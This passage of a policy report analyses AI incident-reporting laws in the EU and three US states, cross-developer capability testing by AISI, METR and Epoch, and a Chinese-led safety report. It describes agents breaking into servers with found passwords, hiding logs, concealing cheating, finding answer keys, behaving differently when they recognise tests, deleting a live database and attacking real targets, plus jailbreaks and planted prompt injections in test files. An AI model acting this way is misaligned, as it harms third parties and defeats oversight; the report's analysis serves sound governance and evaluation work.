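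Illinois revived the idea of mandatory audits in July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. From 2028, large developers must hire an auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid copying or require the auditor to read them on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

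The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* doesn't require these auditors to check whether developers report their incidents. It limits the audit to compliance with Section 10, on safety frameworks and transparency, while the duty to report incidents is in Section 15. An auditor will examine whether a developer follows its own procedures for identifying incidents, and might come across an unreported one that way.

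| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty begins | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| First report due | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| First yearly summary | Not required | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
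| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover, or €15 million if higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### A break-in without damage

Suppose a developer is testing an agent on a programming task. The agent finds a password left in a public file, uses it to enter another company's server and reads a few documents. It changes nothing, and the company loses no money. This is an incident under the broad definition, though the OECD would presumably call it a hazard. The table compares the legal definitions and applies them to this case.

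| Event | EU AI Act | EU Code of Practice | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or injury | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | Same; 10 days for a death, 15 for serious harm | More than 50 people in a catastrophe, or one person after loss of control or misuse of weights |
| Damage to property | Serious harm | Same; 15 days | More than $1 billion in a catastrophe |
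| Disruption of critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible | Same; 2 days | Only if it meets another condition |
| Breach of fundamental rights | Yes | Same; 15 days | No |
| Cybersecurity breach | Only if it leads to a listed harm | Serious breaches; 5 days | Only if it meets another condition |
| Model deceives its developer | Only if it leads to a listed harm | Only if it leads to a listed harm or breach | If it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |
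| **The agent's break-in** | **Probably not** | **Probably, within 5 days** | **No, unless the agent also deceived its developer** |

The first three kinds of incident in the state laws all require serious consequences. The fourth could apply if, for example, the agent had deleted the record of its login to hide it from the developer. The exception for tests would not apply, because the developer had designed a test of programming, not deception. But the developer would have to decide whether the deletion demonstrated a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. One company might decide that it did and another might consider the deletion a minor oddity, so their incident counts would differ even if their agents behaved identically.

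The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 could have covered the break-in. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) records that this version had a higher threshold for catastrophic harm, at 100 deaths rather than 50. But it also covered cases where a model acted on its own without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amendments that brought New York into line with California removed this provision.

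In the EU, the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks, so a developer that had signed it would probably have to report the break-in. But the developer could argue that a breach without damage isn't serious. It could also claim the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, especially if it had never released the model. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and a regulator could reply that an agent on another company's server was clearly operating in such conditions. Whether the exemption applies matters a great deal for a pooled report, because most of the known cases of 2026 happened during training or testing.

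The case for reporting to California is stronger for the Hugging Face attack than for this break-in, because the UN panel found that the agents had tried to conceal evidence of cheating. The case is weaker for the breach of the Australian Medicare portal, because nobody has shown that the agent deceived OpenAI. None of the four laws would have required OpenAI to notify Hugging Face or Services Australia. Developers report to regulators, who decide who else should know.

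### Who may see the reports

All three states exempt individual incident reports from their public-records laws, along with the summaries of risk from internal use, so journalists and researchers cannot demand to see either. California's legislature reasoned that releasing the reports could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

Officials in California and Illinois can pass the reports on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Neither state lists foreign governments or international bodies as recipients, so the editors of an international report would probably have to get the data from the federal government, if it was willing to share it.

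New York's wording is looser, as its office may send reports to "other governmental entities" without specifying that these must be American. A foreign AI safety institute might qualify, though an international organisation such as the OECD is less clearly a governmental entity, and a private group of scientists isn't one. Reports that New York passes on also remain exempt from its public-records law.

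The EU has the clearest power to share data abroad. Article 78 of the AI Act protects trade secrets and other confidential information, but allows the Commission to exchange it with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if they have a confidentiality agreement that guarantees adequate protection. An arrangement between the AI Office and a few foreign regulators therefore looks legally possible, though it would not by itself allow anyone to publish the information exchanged. In its draft guidance, the Commission also aims to align the Act's incident monitoring with the OECD's framework wherever possible, which would at least make it easier to combine European and other data.

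The editors of a pooled report could use some material without special permission because developers must publish it. All three states require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. Illinois requires these summaries in a machine-readable format, which would save the editors some work. Developers can redact trade secrets but must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. Illinois will also publish a list of the large developers registered with the state, which the editors could use to see which companies the state's anonymous figures might cover.

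### What the yearly summaries will count

California's Office of Emergency Services must send its first yearly summary of critical safety incidents to the legislature and the governor by 1 January 2027. The summary will contain "anonymized and aggregated information" and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, security or public safety. The State of California's register entry for the summary, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed none as of 7 August 2026.

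The public knows very little about how many incidents developers have reported so far. Cal OES runs an online portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents in confidence, but its web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, gives no count of the reports received. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to California unless the company or the state tells them. A total of zero in the first summary could mean that no incident met the definition, that developers read the definition narrowly, or that they failed to report incidents that met it.

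The summaries will also be awkward to combine. Each covers the incidents that officials have reviewed since the previous summary, rather than those that happened in a particular year. A developer that discovered an incident on 20 December 2026 could report it to California as late as 4 January 2027, and the incident would first appear in the January 2028 summary. Illinois's first summary could cover two years of reports, while New York's will cover only one.

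Adding the states' totals together would be a worse mistake. From January 2027, a developer whose model operates in all three states must report the same incident to each of them. If each state reported five incidents for the same period, the true number could be anywhere from five to 15, and would probably be much closer to five. Because the summaries are anonymous, only officials could identify the duplicates, by comparing the original reports. New York's power to share information with other governmental entities seems broad enough to let it send its reports to California.

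### Federal attempts to override the states

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI, directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. New York Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, the National Law Review notes. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Overriding one takes a federal statute or a court ruling. California's legislature anticipated such conflicts by providing that SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

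Illinois still enacted its law seven months after the order. That month, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) described the three state laws as "essentially a national framework", even without federal action. The description fits the definition, which is the same in all three states, but it fits the deadlines and audits less well.

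Congress could also displace the state reports without overriding the state laws. Each state can recognise a federal reporting system as equivalent if it is roughly as strict or stricter, and a developer may then comply with the federal rules instead. New York would still receive a copy of every report. California and Illinois don't require copies, so their yearly totals could fall sharply when developers switched to the federal system, even if the number of incidents didn't change. The editors of a pooled report would need to know when each developer switched.

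### Developers' objections

OpenAI and Meta lobbied against SB 53, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*, though Anthropic supported it. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, makes the industry's case in more detail in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. It does not oppose mandatory reporting but wants a narrow duty with precise definitions. It argues that broad definitions would bury serious cases under trivial ones, and that vague definitions would lead each company to report different things.

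The second argument is right, and the fourth kind of incident in the state laws illustrates the problem. But a definition can be precise without being narrow. "An agent enters another organisation's computer system without permission" is at least as precise as "materially increased catastrophic risk", and it would cover the break-in described above. By October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, which is a lot for one company, but a regulator with adequate staff should be able to handle that volume of reports.

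The forum would leave near misses and early warnings to voluntary sharing. Its members agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and it reports that this has led to "concrete safety and security improvements". It gives no examples or figures, so outsiders can't judge how much the exchange achieves. Companies may well be franker with each other than with a regulator, as WANO's peer reviews suggest. But a government can't learn from such an exchange how often near misses happen. California's legislature made reporting mandatory because it found that not all developers were voluntarily reporting consistently and sufficiently.

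If voluntary sharing triggered a legal duty to report, it could also become riskier for companies, and the forum fears they would share less. This concern is reasonable. NASA's scheme for pilots works partly because it is separate from the regulator. But a developer that knows enough about an incident to warn its competitors usually knows enough to report it, so the reporting period would often have started already. A legislature could specify that receiving only a vague suspicion from a competitor does not start the reporting period.

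Another objection is that short deadlines may force companies to report before they understand what happened. The forum warns of unreliable reports if regulators expect a root-cause analysis within a few days. The laws already address most of this concern. The three states initially ask for little more than a date and a short description, and let developers amend their reports later. The EU's Code gives developers until 60 days after resolving an incident to complete their account. OpenAI itself came to accept early notification after the Medicare breach.

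Companies also worry that a candid report could be used against them. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cites the Commission's assurance that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but questions whether this will always hold in practice. The assurance does not bind American courts, and the states' public-records exemptions don't by themselves prevent a claimant from demanding the developer's own copy in a lawsuit. A law barring the use of incident reports as evidence against the company would remove much of this risk, and could still let victims sue using other evidence, such as server logs.

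Lawyers for the industry complain about conflicting rules. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. From January 2027, a developer might have to report one incident to California, New York, two offices in Illinois and the EU's AI Office, with different deadlines. This would be a modest nuisance for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A common form that every authority accepted would reduce the work. If the form included a shared reference number for each incident, officials could also remove duplicates from their totals.

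## Measuring capabilities across rival developers

Incident reports depend on what developers notice and choose to pass on. Capabilities are easier to compare, because one laboratory can give the same test to models from several developers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done this since November 2023. For two years it shared its results mainly with government and AI companies, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In December 2025 it published its first public account of the trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. This is the nearest thing so far to a pooled report on what frontier models can do.

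### More than 30 models, none of them named

The Trends Report covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. It doesn't name them, but AISI's other publications suggest whose models it tests. AISI's list of posts includes evaluations of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and tests of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Meta and xAI don't appear on the list, though AISI may have tested their models without publishing the results.

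Developers give AISI access to their models through an API, the kind of connection that customers' software uses. Sometimes AISI gets a model before its release, or a version with different safeguards from the public one. The safeguards matter because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it. Further training might bring out hidden abilities, but AISI often cannot do it, and it warns that it may underestimate what models can do.

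AISI normally runs each task ten times per model and charts the best result so far. These are some of the main trends:

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks completed | Under 9%, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 |
| Hour-long software tasks completed | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Length of cyber tasks completed half the time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour, mid-2025 |
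| Simplified self-replication tasks completed | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
| Expert time needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

Some of AISI's other figures are easy to misread. The best models score almost 90% higher than human experts on questions about failed laboratory experiments. This is a relative difference, since the experts scored 44% and the models a little over 80%. A perfect score would be only 127% above the experts' score, so this measure will soon flatten, however capable the models become.

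The last row of the table is the closest to a safety indicator, but it compares only two models. AISI found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many kinds of forbidden request, in every system it tested, and basic, widely available ones worked on some recent models. More capable models were hardly any better defended. The hours needed to break a model's safeguards also depend on the attackers. In February 2026 AISI published an automated method for defeating the strongest defences, and testers using it could break unchanged safeguards much faster. To keep the series comparable, AISI would have to attack some older models again with the new method.

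AISI says it wants to show trends rather than rank developers. Anonymity probably also makes developers more willing to take part, but it means readers can't tell whether all companies are improving or only one. A line showing the best result so far can't fall, and if a leading developer stopped supplying its models, the line might go flat and look like a slowdown in AI. AISI could prevent this misreading by stating how many developers and models each point covers.

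AISI names models in separate posts. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorization more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web reports that this happened in 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If AISI repeated this test every year on every developer's models, it would have a safety indicator.

AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions of the Trends Report, but its list of publications had no second edition on 25 November 2026. One of the report's headline trends, that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, was out of date long before then. In February 2026 AISI cut its estimate to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier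 projections* (2026). The revised estimate implies growth by a factor of 5.9 over a year, rather than 2.8. The two models also completed nearly all of the longest tasks in the suite, so AISI needs harder ones to measure how much further the trend goes.

### Three laboratories, one model

AISI can compare models fairly well because it runs the tests itself. An international report would need results from several laboratories, and these can differ even for the same model. In autumn 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) had its American, British and Singaporean members test Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on publicly available questions.

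| Test | Singapore | UK | US | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, at first | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 6.5 points |
| School mathematics, after corrections | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 1.6 points |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 9.4 points |

In mathematics, Singapore's institute at first recorded nearly three times as many wrong answers as the American one. The institutes compared their code and logs and traced the differences to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long that text could be. For reading comprehension, they had deliberately written different instructions. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent longer refining the prompt, which probably explains its higher score.

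The British team reported a reading score of 73.3 ± 0.4, and the American team reported 82.7 ± 0.3. These margins are much smaller than the 9.4-point gap between the scores because they leave out differences in method. The WMO includes the spread among its eight datasets in the uncertainty it reports for global temperature. A pooled AI report should do this whenever several laboratories have run the same test.

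The three teams met weekly to resolve their differences over a handful of tests. Doing the same for a report with hundreds of scores would be a lot of work. As an easier remedy, they discussed registering the details of an experiment before running it.

### The network and its later tests

The network changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

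The network (NAAIMES, 2026) published its first best-practice document in July, mainly for independent evaluators. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers the settings for producing answers and the rules for scoring them, both of which went wrong in the mathematics test.

After the pilot, the network tested how models behave in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the work, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) presented it in Paris in February 2025. A test of AI agents followed in July. The United States had helped to lead the pilot, but the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) does not list it among the participants in the language test. It was not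 among the participants in the agent test either.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found only these three published exercises, so the network seems to have published no new joint test for more than a year. Adan and colleagues also found that the institutes that led each exercise ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, progressed from labelling results to writing tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. They argue that an evaluator is independent only if it can choose its methods, repeat its tests and keep going over time. By that standard, ten governments could sign a pooled report even though only a few of them could check its figures.

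### Is a clumsy agent a dangerous one?

The agent test is the most ambitious of the three, and it shows how many different risks a single "safety" score can cover. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one half on fraud and leaks of private information, led by Singapore, and another on cyberattacks, led by Britain.

Singapore tested two unnamed models as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained an instruction to send someone's money or data to a stranger. The agents used simulated tools, so they couldn't do real damage.

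The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average, and the smaller one 23%. But an agent could fail without doing anything harmful, because refusing an innocent task and some errors in using the tools also counted as fails. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. If next year's agents improved only at using tools, their pass rate would rise and they would look safer. A yearly report should therefore count harmful actions separately from unfinished tasks.

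The sample was also small. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46%, chance alone gives a margin of about eight points either way:

2 × √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 156) ≈ 0.08

Singapore ran each combination of model and language only once, so one language could easily seem safer than another by luck.

Two other models graded the agents, and people checked the grades. One grader disagreed with the people in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The graders were usually more lenient than the people. When an agent started on a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, people failed it for going along with the request, but some graders passed it because it hadn't finished. A report that replaced its grader with a newer model could therefore record a fall in safety only because the new grader was stricter.

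AISI, its Australian counterpart and the EU's AI Office ran the cyber half, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They gave two open models hacking puzzles and varied one setting at a time. Most settings made little difference. Doubling the maximum amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), hardly improved its results. In 2026, however, AISI found that raising such limits changed both what agents could do and how fast the frontier appeared to move. A limit that barely affected one year's results could therefore hide progress in a later year, even if the editors kept the tests the same.

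Luck matters here too. On one set of 79 puzzles, one of the models solved 45 of them in some attempts but not in others. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of solving a puzzle each time. Its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

The report could publish how often a model succeeds at least once in several attempts, since an attacker may need only one success, or how often it succeeds in all of them, since a business wants an agent that works every time. Either measure would work, as long as the report used the same one every year.

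### One model with two scores

The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. In September 2026, the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

The standard harness is better for comparing developers because every model gets the same tools, while the tailored harness better shows what a skilled user can get out of Astra. A report that used 62.7% one year and a score from a tailored harness the next could show a rise of 37 points without any change in the model. The overall trend is clear with either harness, since the best score in March was about 0.5%.

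AISI found a smaller effect in its own cyber tests, where a better harness raised one model's score by nearly ten points. The better harness also reached a 25% success rate with only 13% as many tokens. An attacker using it could therefore do the same work for much less money, which a table of scores alone would not show.

### How long is GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon?

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating, such as finding the answer key instead of solving the problem.

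Suppose a model tries a task ten times. It succeeds honestly four times, cheats three times and fails three times. Its success rate depends on what happens to the three cheating runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 4 of 10, or 40% |
| Leave it out | 4 of 7, or 57% |
| Count it as success | 7 of 10, or 70% |

METR gets its lowest figure for Sol by counting cheating as failure and its highest by counting it as success. The middle figure presumably excludes the cheating runs. Changes in the success rate have a large effect on the time horizon because METR fits a curve to the results and defines the horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, a small upward shift in the curve moves that point a long way.

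The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every four months, a 24-fold increase would take about a year and a half, so how cheating is treated could easily affect the result more than a year of improvement would. METR also considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the two higher figures can't be taken as precise measurements.

Counting cheating as failure seems the best way to measure honest work, but it would be a poor measure of danger, because an agent that breaks into the scoring system has shown a worrying ability. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations in 2026, so a pooled report could publish the cheating rate as a separate indicator.

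### A test that lasted 14 months

Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of mathematics problems, in July 2025. At the time, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and it later solved the last problem that no AI system had solved before. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning its problems could no longer distinguish between the best models.

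A yearly report with a cutoff of 30 June would have had only one useful reading, in 2026. That reading would have needed a footnote, because Epoch replaced the problems that June after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 50. Corrections could explain a rise of a few points, but not one from 5% to 97.6%.

### Models that recognise a test

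AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its tests for signs that models had deliberately done badly. It found no model that said it intended to, but in a few cases a model noticed that it was being evaluated and acted differently. Seah and colleagues tested two models and saw at least two such cases with one and five with the other, in English alone. One agent produced false personal data for an application and advised using such "simulations" responsibly.

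A growing ability to recognise tests would distort a safety trend. Suppose models do something harmful in 10% of real tasks but behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test:

measured rate = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

If models behave unsafely 10% of the time in real use but never in tests they recognise, then recognising a tenth of the tests one year and half of them the next would lower the measured rate of unsafe behaviour from 9% to 5%. The models would seem nearly twice as safe, although their behaviour in real use had not changed.

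More realistic tests are harder for models to recognise as tests, but they can be dangerous to run. Simulated tools are safe, though Seah and colleagues found that quirks in the tools sometimes showed models that they were being tested. An agent with real tools and an internet connection can attack real targets. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AISI's agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI has since changed its security and says more work remains.

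### Linking old tests to new ones

Tests wear out, so a long series has to connect them somehow. Epoch does this in its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number per model. It assumes that each model has a certain ability and each test a certain difficulty, and that the score depends on the difference between them:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

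Here *s* measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch's software searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores at once.

A simple case with invented scores shows how the link works. Set *s* to 1 and the difficulty of the old test to 0.

| Model | Old test | New test | Ability |
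|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | Not taken | 0 |
| Y | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| Z | 98% | 50% | 4 |

Y's score of 88% on the old test gives it an ability of 2. Y scores only 12% on the new test, so that test must have a difficulty of 4, and Z, which scores 50% on it, must have an ability of 4. By this measure, Z is as far ahead of Y as Y is of X. On the old test alone, Z's lead over Y looks much smaller, because Y's score left little room for improvement.

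GPT-4 scores about 126 on Epoch's scale, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra scores 167. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. No single test has remained useful long enough to measure this whole range.

The result depends heavily on the models that take both tests. If someone had run Y on the new test with a better harness and got 50%, the new test would seem to have a difficulty of only 2. Z's 50% would then also suggest an ability of 2, and the index would show no progress from Y to Z. Real indices use many models and tests, which limits the effect of one bad score, but a change of harness that affected every model could still shift the whole series. The method also assumes that a test's difficulty stays the same. If the answers leak into training data, the test gets easier and newer models look more capable than they are.

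One number may not adequately describe a model's ability, because an index averages away differences between kinds of tasks. AISI estimated that open models lagged behind closed ones by four months on one collection of benchmarks and by up to eight months on METR's longer tasks. It suspects that developers behind the frontier may train more specifically for the popular benchmarks, or that open models struggle more with long tasks.

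Epoch's figures for past models also change slightly when it updates the index. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. A yearly report would therefore need to republish the whole series each time, as WMO does when it adds a dataset.

A linked index of capabilities contains no information about safeguards. A developer could halve the number of harmful answers its model gives without changing the model's position on the index. One could link safety tests in a similar way, but only if laboratories ran the old and new tests on the same models under the same conditions.

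### Who lets the testers in

Anyone can test an open model, so Britain and the United States did not need the developer's permission to jointly assess the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Developers control access to closed models, although the European Commission can now demand it under the AI Act. AISI relies on voluntary agreements, as did the US institute when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let it test their models before and after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that those agreements were not legally binding.

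A third government can also interfere. In late September 2026 the White House asked American developers to stop giving AISI their unreleased models. It argued that American companies should have their systems checked in the United States first, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Anthropic then stopped British officials from examining Claude Mythos 5.1.

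The block lasted about two weeks. On 11 October, Rozen reported for Reuters that the Trump administration had reversed its decision (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the restored access the next day. Asked whether it would last, he said "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

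A two-week block at the wrong moment could cause a yearly series to miss its most important model. Testing the public version later would not fully fill the gap, because its safeguards could hide some of the model's abilities.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer, could see more than testers who use an API. They could follow a model through its development and notice if the developer gave other testers a weaker version. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to admitting them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. But a pooled report would benefit only if the evaluators could publish their findings in a common form. OpenAI had kept the right to remove non-public information from METR's report that summer.

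Models that developers keep for internal use are the largest gap in the public scores. An unreleased OpenAI research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, and a reader of the public benchmark tables in July 2026 could not have known how capable it was. Testers have begun testing the systems around such models, and by that month AISI was attacking frontier companies' internal monitors to find out what they missed. A pooled report could ask each developer for the date and score of its best internal model on a few agreed tests, without asking for the model's name or how it works. Even with rough figures, governments could estimate how many months the public scores lag behind the laboratories.

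## The World Internet Conference report and the US-China divide

The international network of government testers has no Chinese member, although Chinese developers make some of the most capable open models. A pooled report without those models would miss a large part of the frontier. In November 2026 a mostly Chinese group began a yearly series with *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026). Zeng Yi is at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is at the University of Cambridge.

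### Who stands behind it

China's internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China) and Zhejiang province started the World Internet Conference in 2014 as a yearly meeting in the town of Wuzhen. In 2022 it became an international organisation with headquarters in Beijing. Alibaba and Tencent were among the founders, and the regulator's head became the first chairman. Premier Li Qiang gave the keynote speech at the 2026 summit, according to Global Times' *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit* (2026).

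The report's publisher therefore has close ties to the agency that regulates many of its contributors. The writers state that their conclusions do not represent the position of any institution or country. But Zeng has also praised Chinese policy in a state newspaper article, *China's AI initiative focuses on openness, risk management* (Zeng, 2026), which credits China with "unique institutional advantages" in governing AI.

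More than 50 organisations contributed content or comments, including the developers Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent. The list does not include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.ai, the Chinese developers whose models Britain's AI Security Institute has tested. No American developer took part either. The foreign contributors include Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and two people from SaferAI, a French non-profit. Ó hÉigeartaigh is not among the 11 members of the writing group, who all work for Chinese institutions or for the conference itself.

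### Did the companies hand over any data?

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh base the risk analysis on safety evaluations, public incident records and expert judgement. Their charts of AI capabilities use figures from outside testers such as METR and Epoch AI. For the safety work of Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, they cite the companies' already published white papers but give no incident counts, usage figures or internal test results from any of the four.

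Beijing-AISI runs its own set of tests, ForesightSafety Bench, in which some models exceeded their permissions or ignored a person's instruction to stop. These results would be useful in a pooled report, but the half sentence that mentions them doesn't name the models or give their failure rates.

The examples of agents going wrong come from American companies: OpenAI's and Anthropic's break-ins, and a coding agent that deleted a company's live database after the user asked it to pause changes. This probably reflects who publishes such failures rather than whose agents behave worst.

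For incidents in general, the writers rely on the OECD's monitor, which compiles its entries from news reports. It recorded about 2,700 incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and slightly more than that in the first eight months of 2026. If the pace held, the total for 2026 would be about half as high again as in 2025:

4,600 × 12 ÷ 8 = 6,900

The report warns in a footnote that growth in these records is not the same as growth in actual incidents. It disregards this warning in its severity rating for criminal misuse, which says that "incident numbers continue to rise rapidly".

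### Six countries out of 24

The most original part of the report is an assessment of how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI, based on public information up to 31 August 2026. The sample has 13 high-income countries, including the United States and Britain, eight upper-middle-income ones, including China, and three poorer ones: Egypt, Ethiopia and India. The writers put each country in a tier on 22 indicators, grouped into six dimensions. The top two tiers, S and A, mean a country has "relatively stable arrangements".

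| Dimension | Assessments in the top two tiers | Weakest indicator | Countries in the top two tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Resources and implementation | 7 of 24 |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Registering and auditing AI systems | 6 of 24 |
| International co-ordination and capacity building | 41% | Cross-border notification and exercises | 7 of 24 |
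| Verification and compliance | 36% | Incident reporting and near-miss sharing | 6 of 24 |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Controls on deployment | 5 of 24 |
| Accountability | 27% | Data, supply chains and open-source models | 5 of 24 |

Each percentage is a simple average. Verification has three indicators, and the numbers of countries in the top tiers are 10 for disclosure, 10 for independent checks and 6 for incident reporting:

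(10 + 10 + 6) ÷ (3 × 24) = 36%

Only a quarter of the countries in the sample have stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The number of separate systems may be even smaller, because France, Germany and Italy are all included and all fall under the EU's AI Act. Countries were also chosen partly because public information about them was available, so the share in the rest of the world is probably lower.

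The incident reporting indicator covers six things, including whether a country has an official channel, a legal duty to report and rules that cover near misses. It also considers evidence that officials have handled specific cases, so a country that handled every report in secret could score badly. The indicator can show that a country has a working system, but not how many incidents pass through it.

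The assessment would be quite easy to repeat every year, since most of the evidence consists of laws and official websites. But a new law in just one of the 24 countries could raise an indicator by four percentage points, so small changes would mean little. Beijing-AISI would also be grading its own government every year. The writers say the results are not a ranking, but the Chinese and American results would be more convincing if an outside team also scored the same countries from the same documents.

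### The same break-in under different headings

The *International AI Safety Report* groups risks into three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh use five categories, defined by the kind of harm.

| Subject | International AI Safety Report | World Internet Conference report |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and other crime | Malicious use | Misuse and criminal risks |
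| Fake videos and manipulation | Malicious use | Information integrity risks |
| Help with biological weapons | Malicious use | Misuse, or catastrophic and existential risks |
| Unreliable systems | Malfunctions | Critical system risks, if they affect vital services |
| Loss of control | Malfunctions | Catastrophic and existential risks |
| Jobs and human autonomy | Systemic risks | Social cognition and structural risks |

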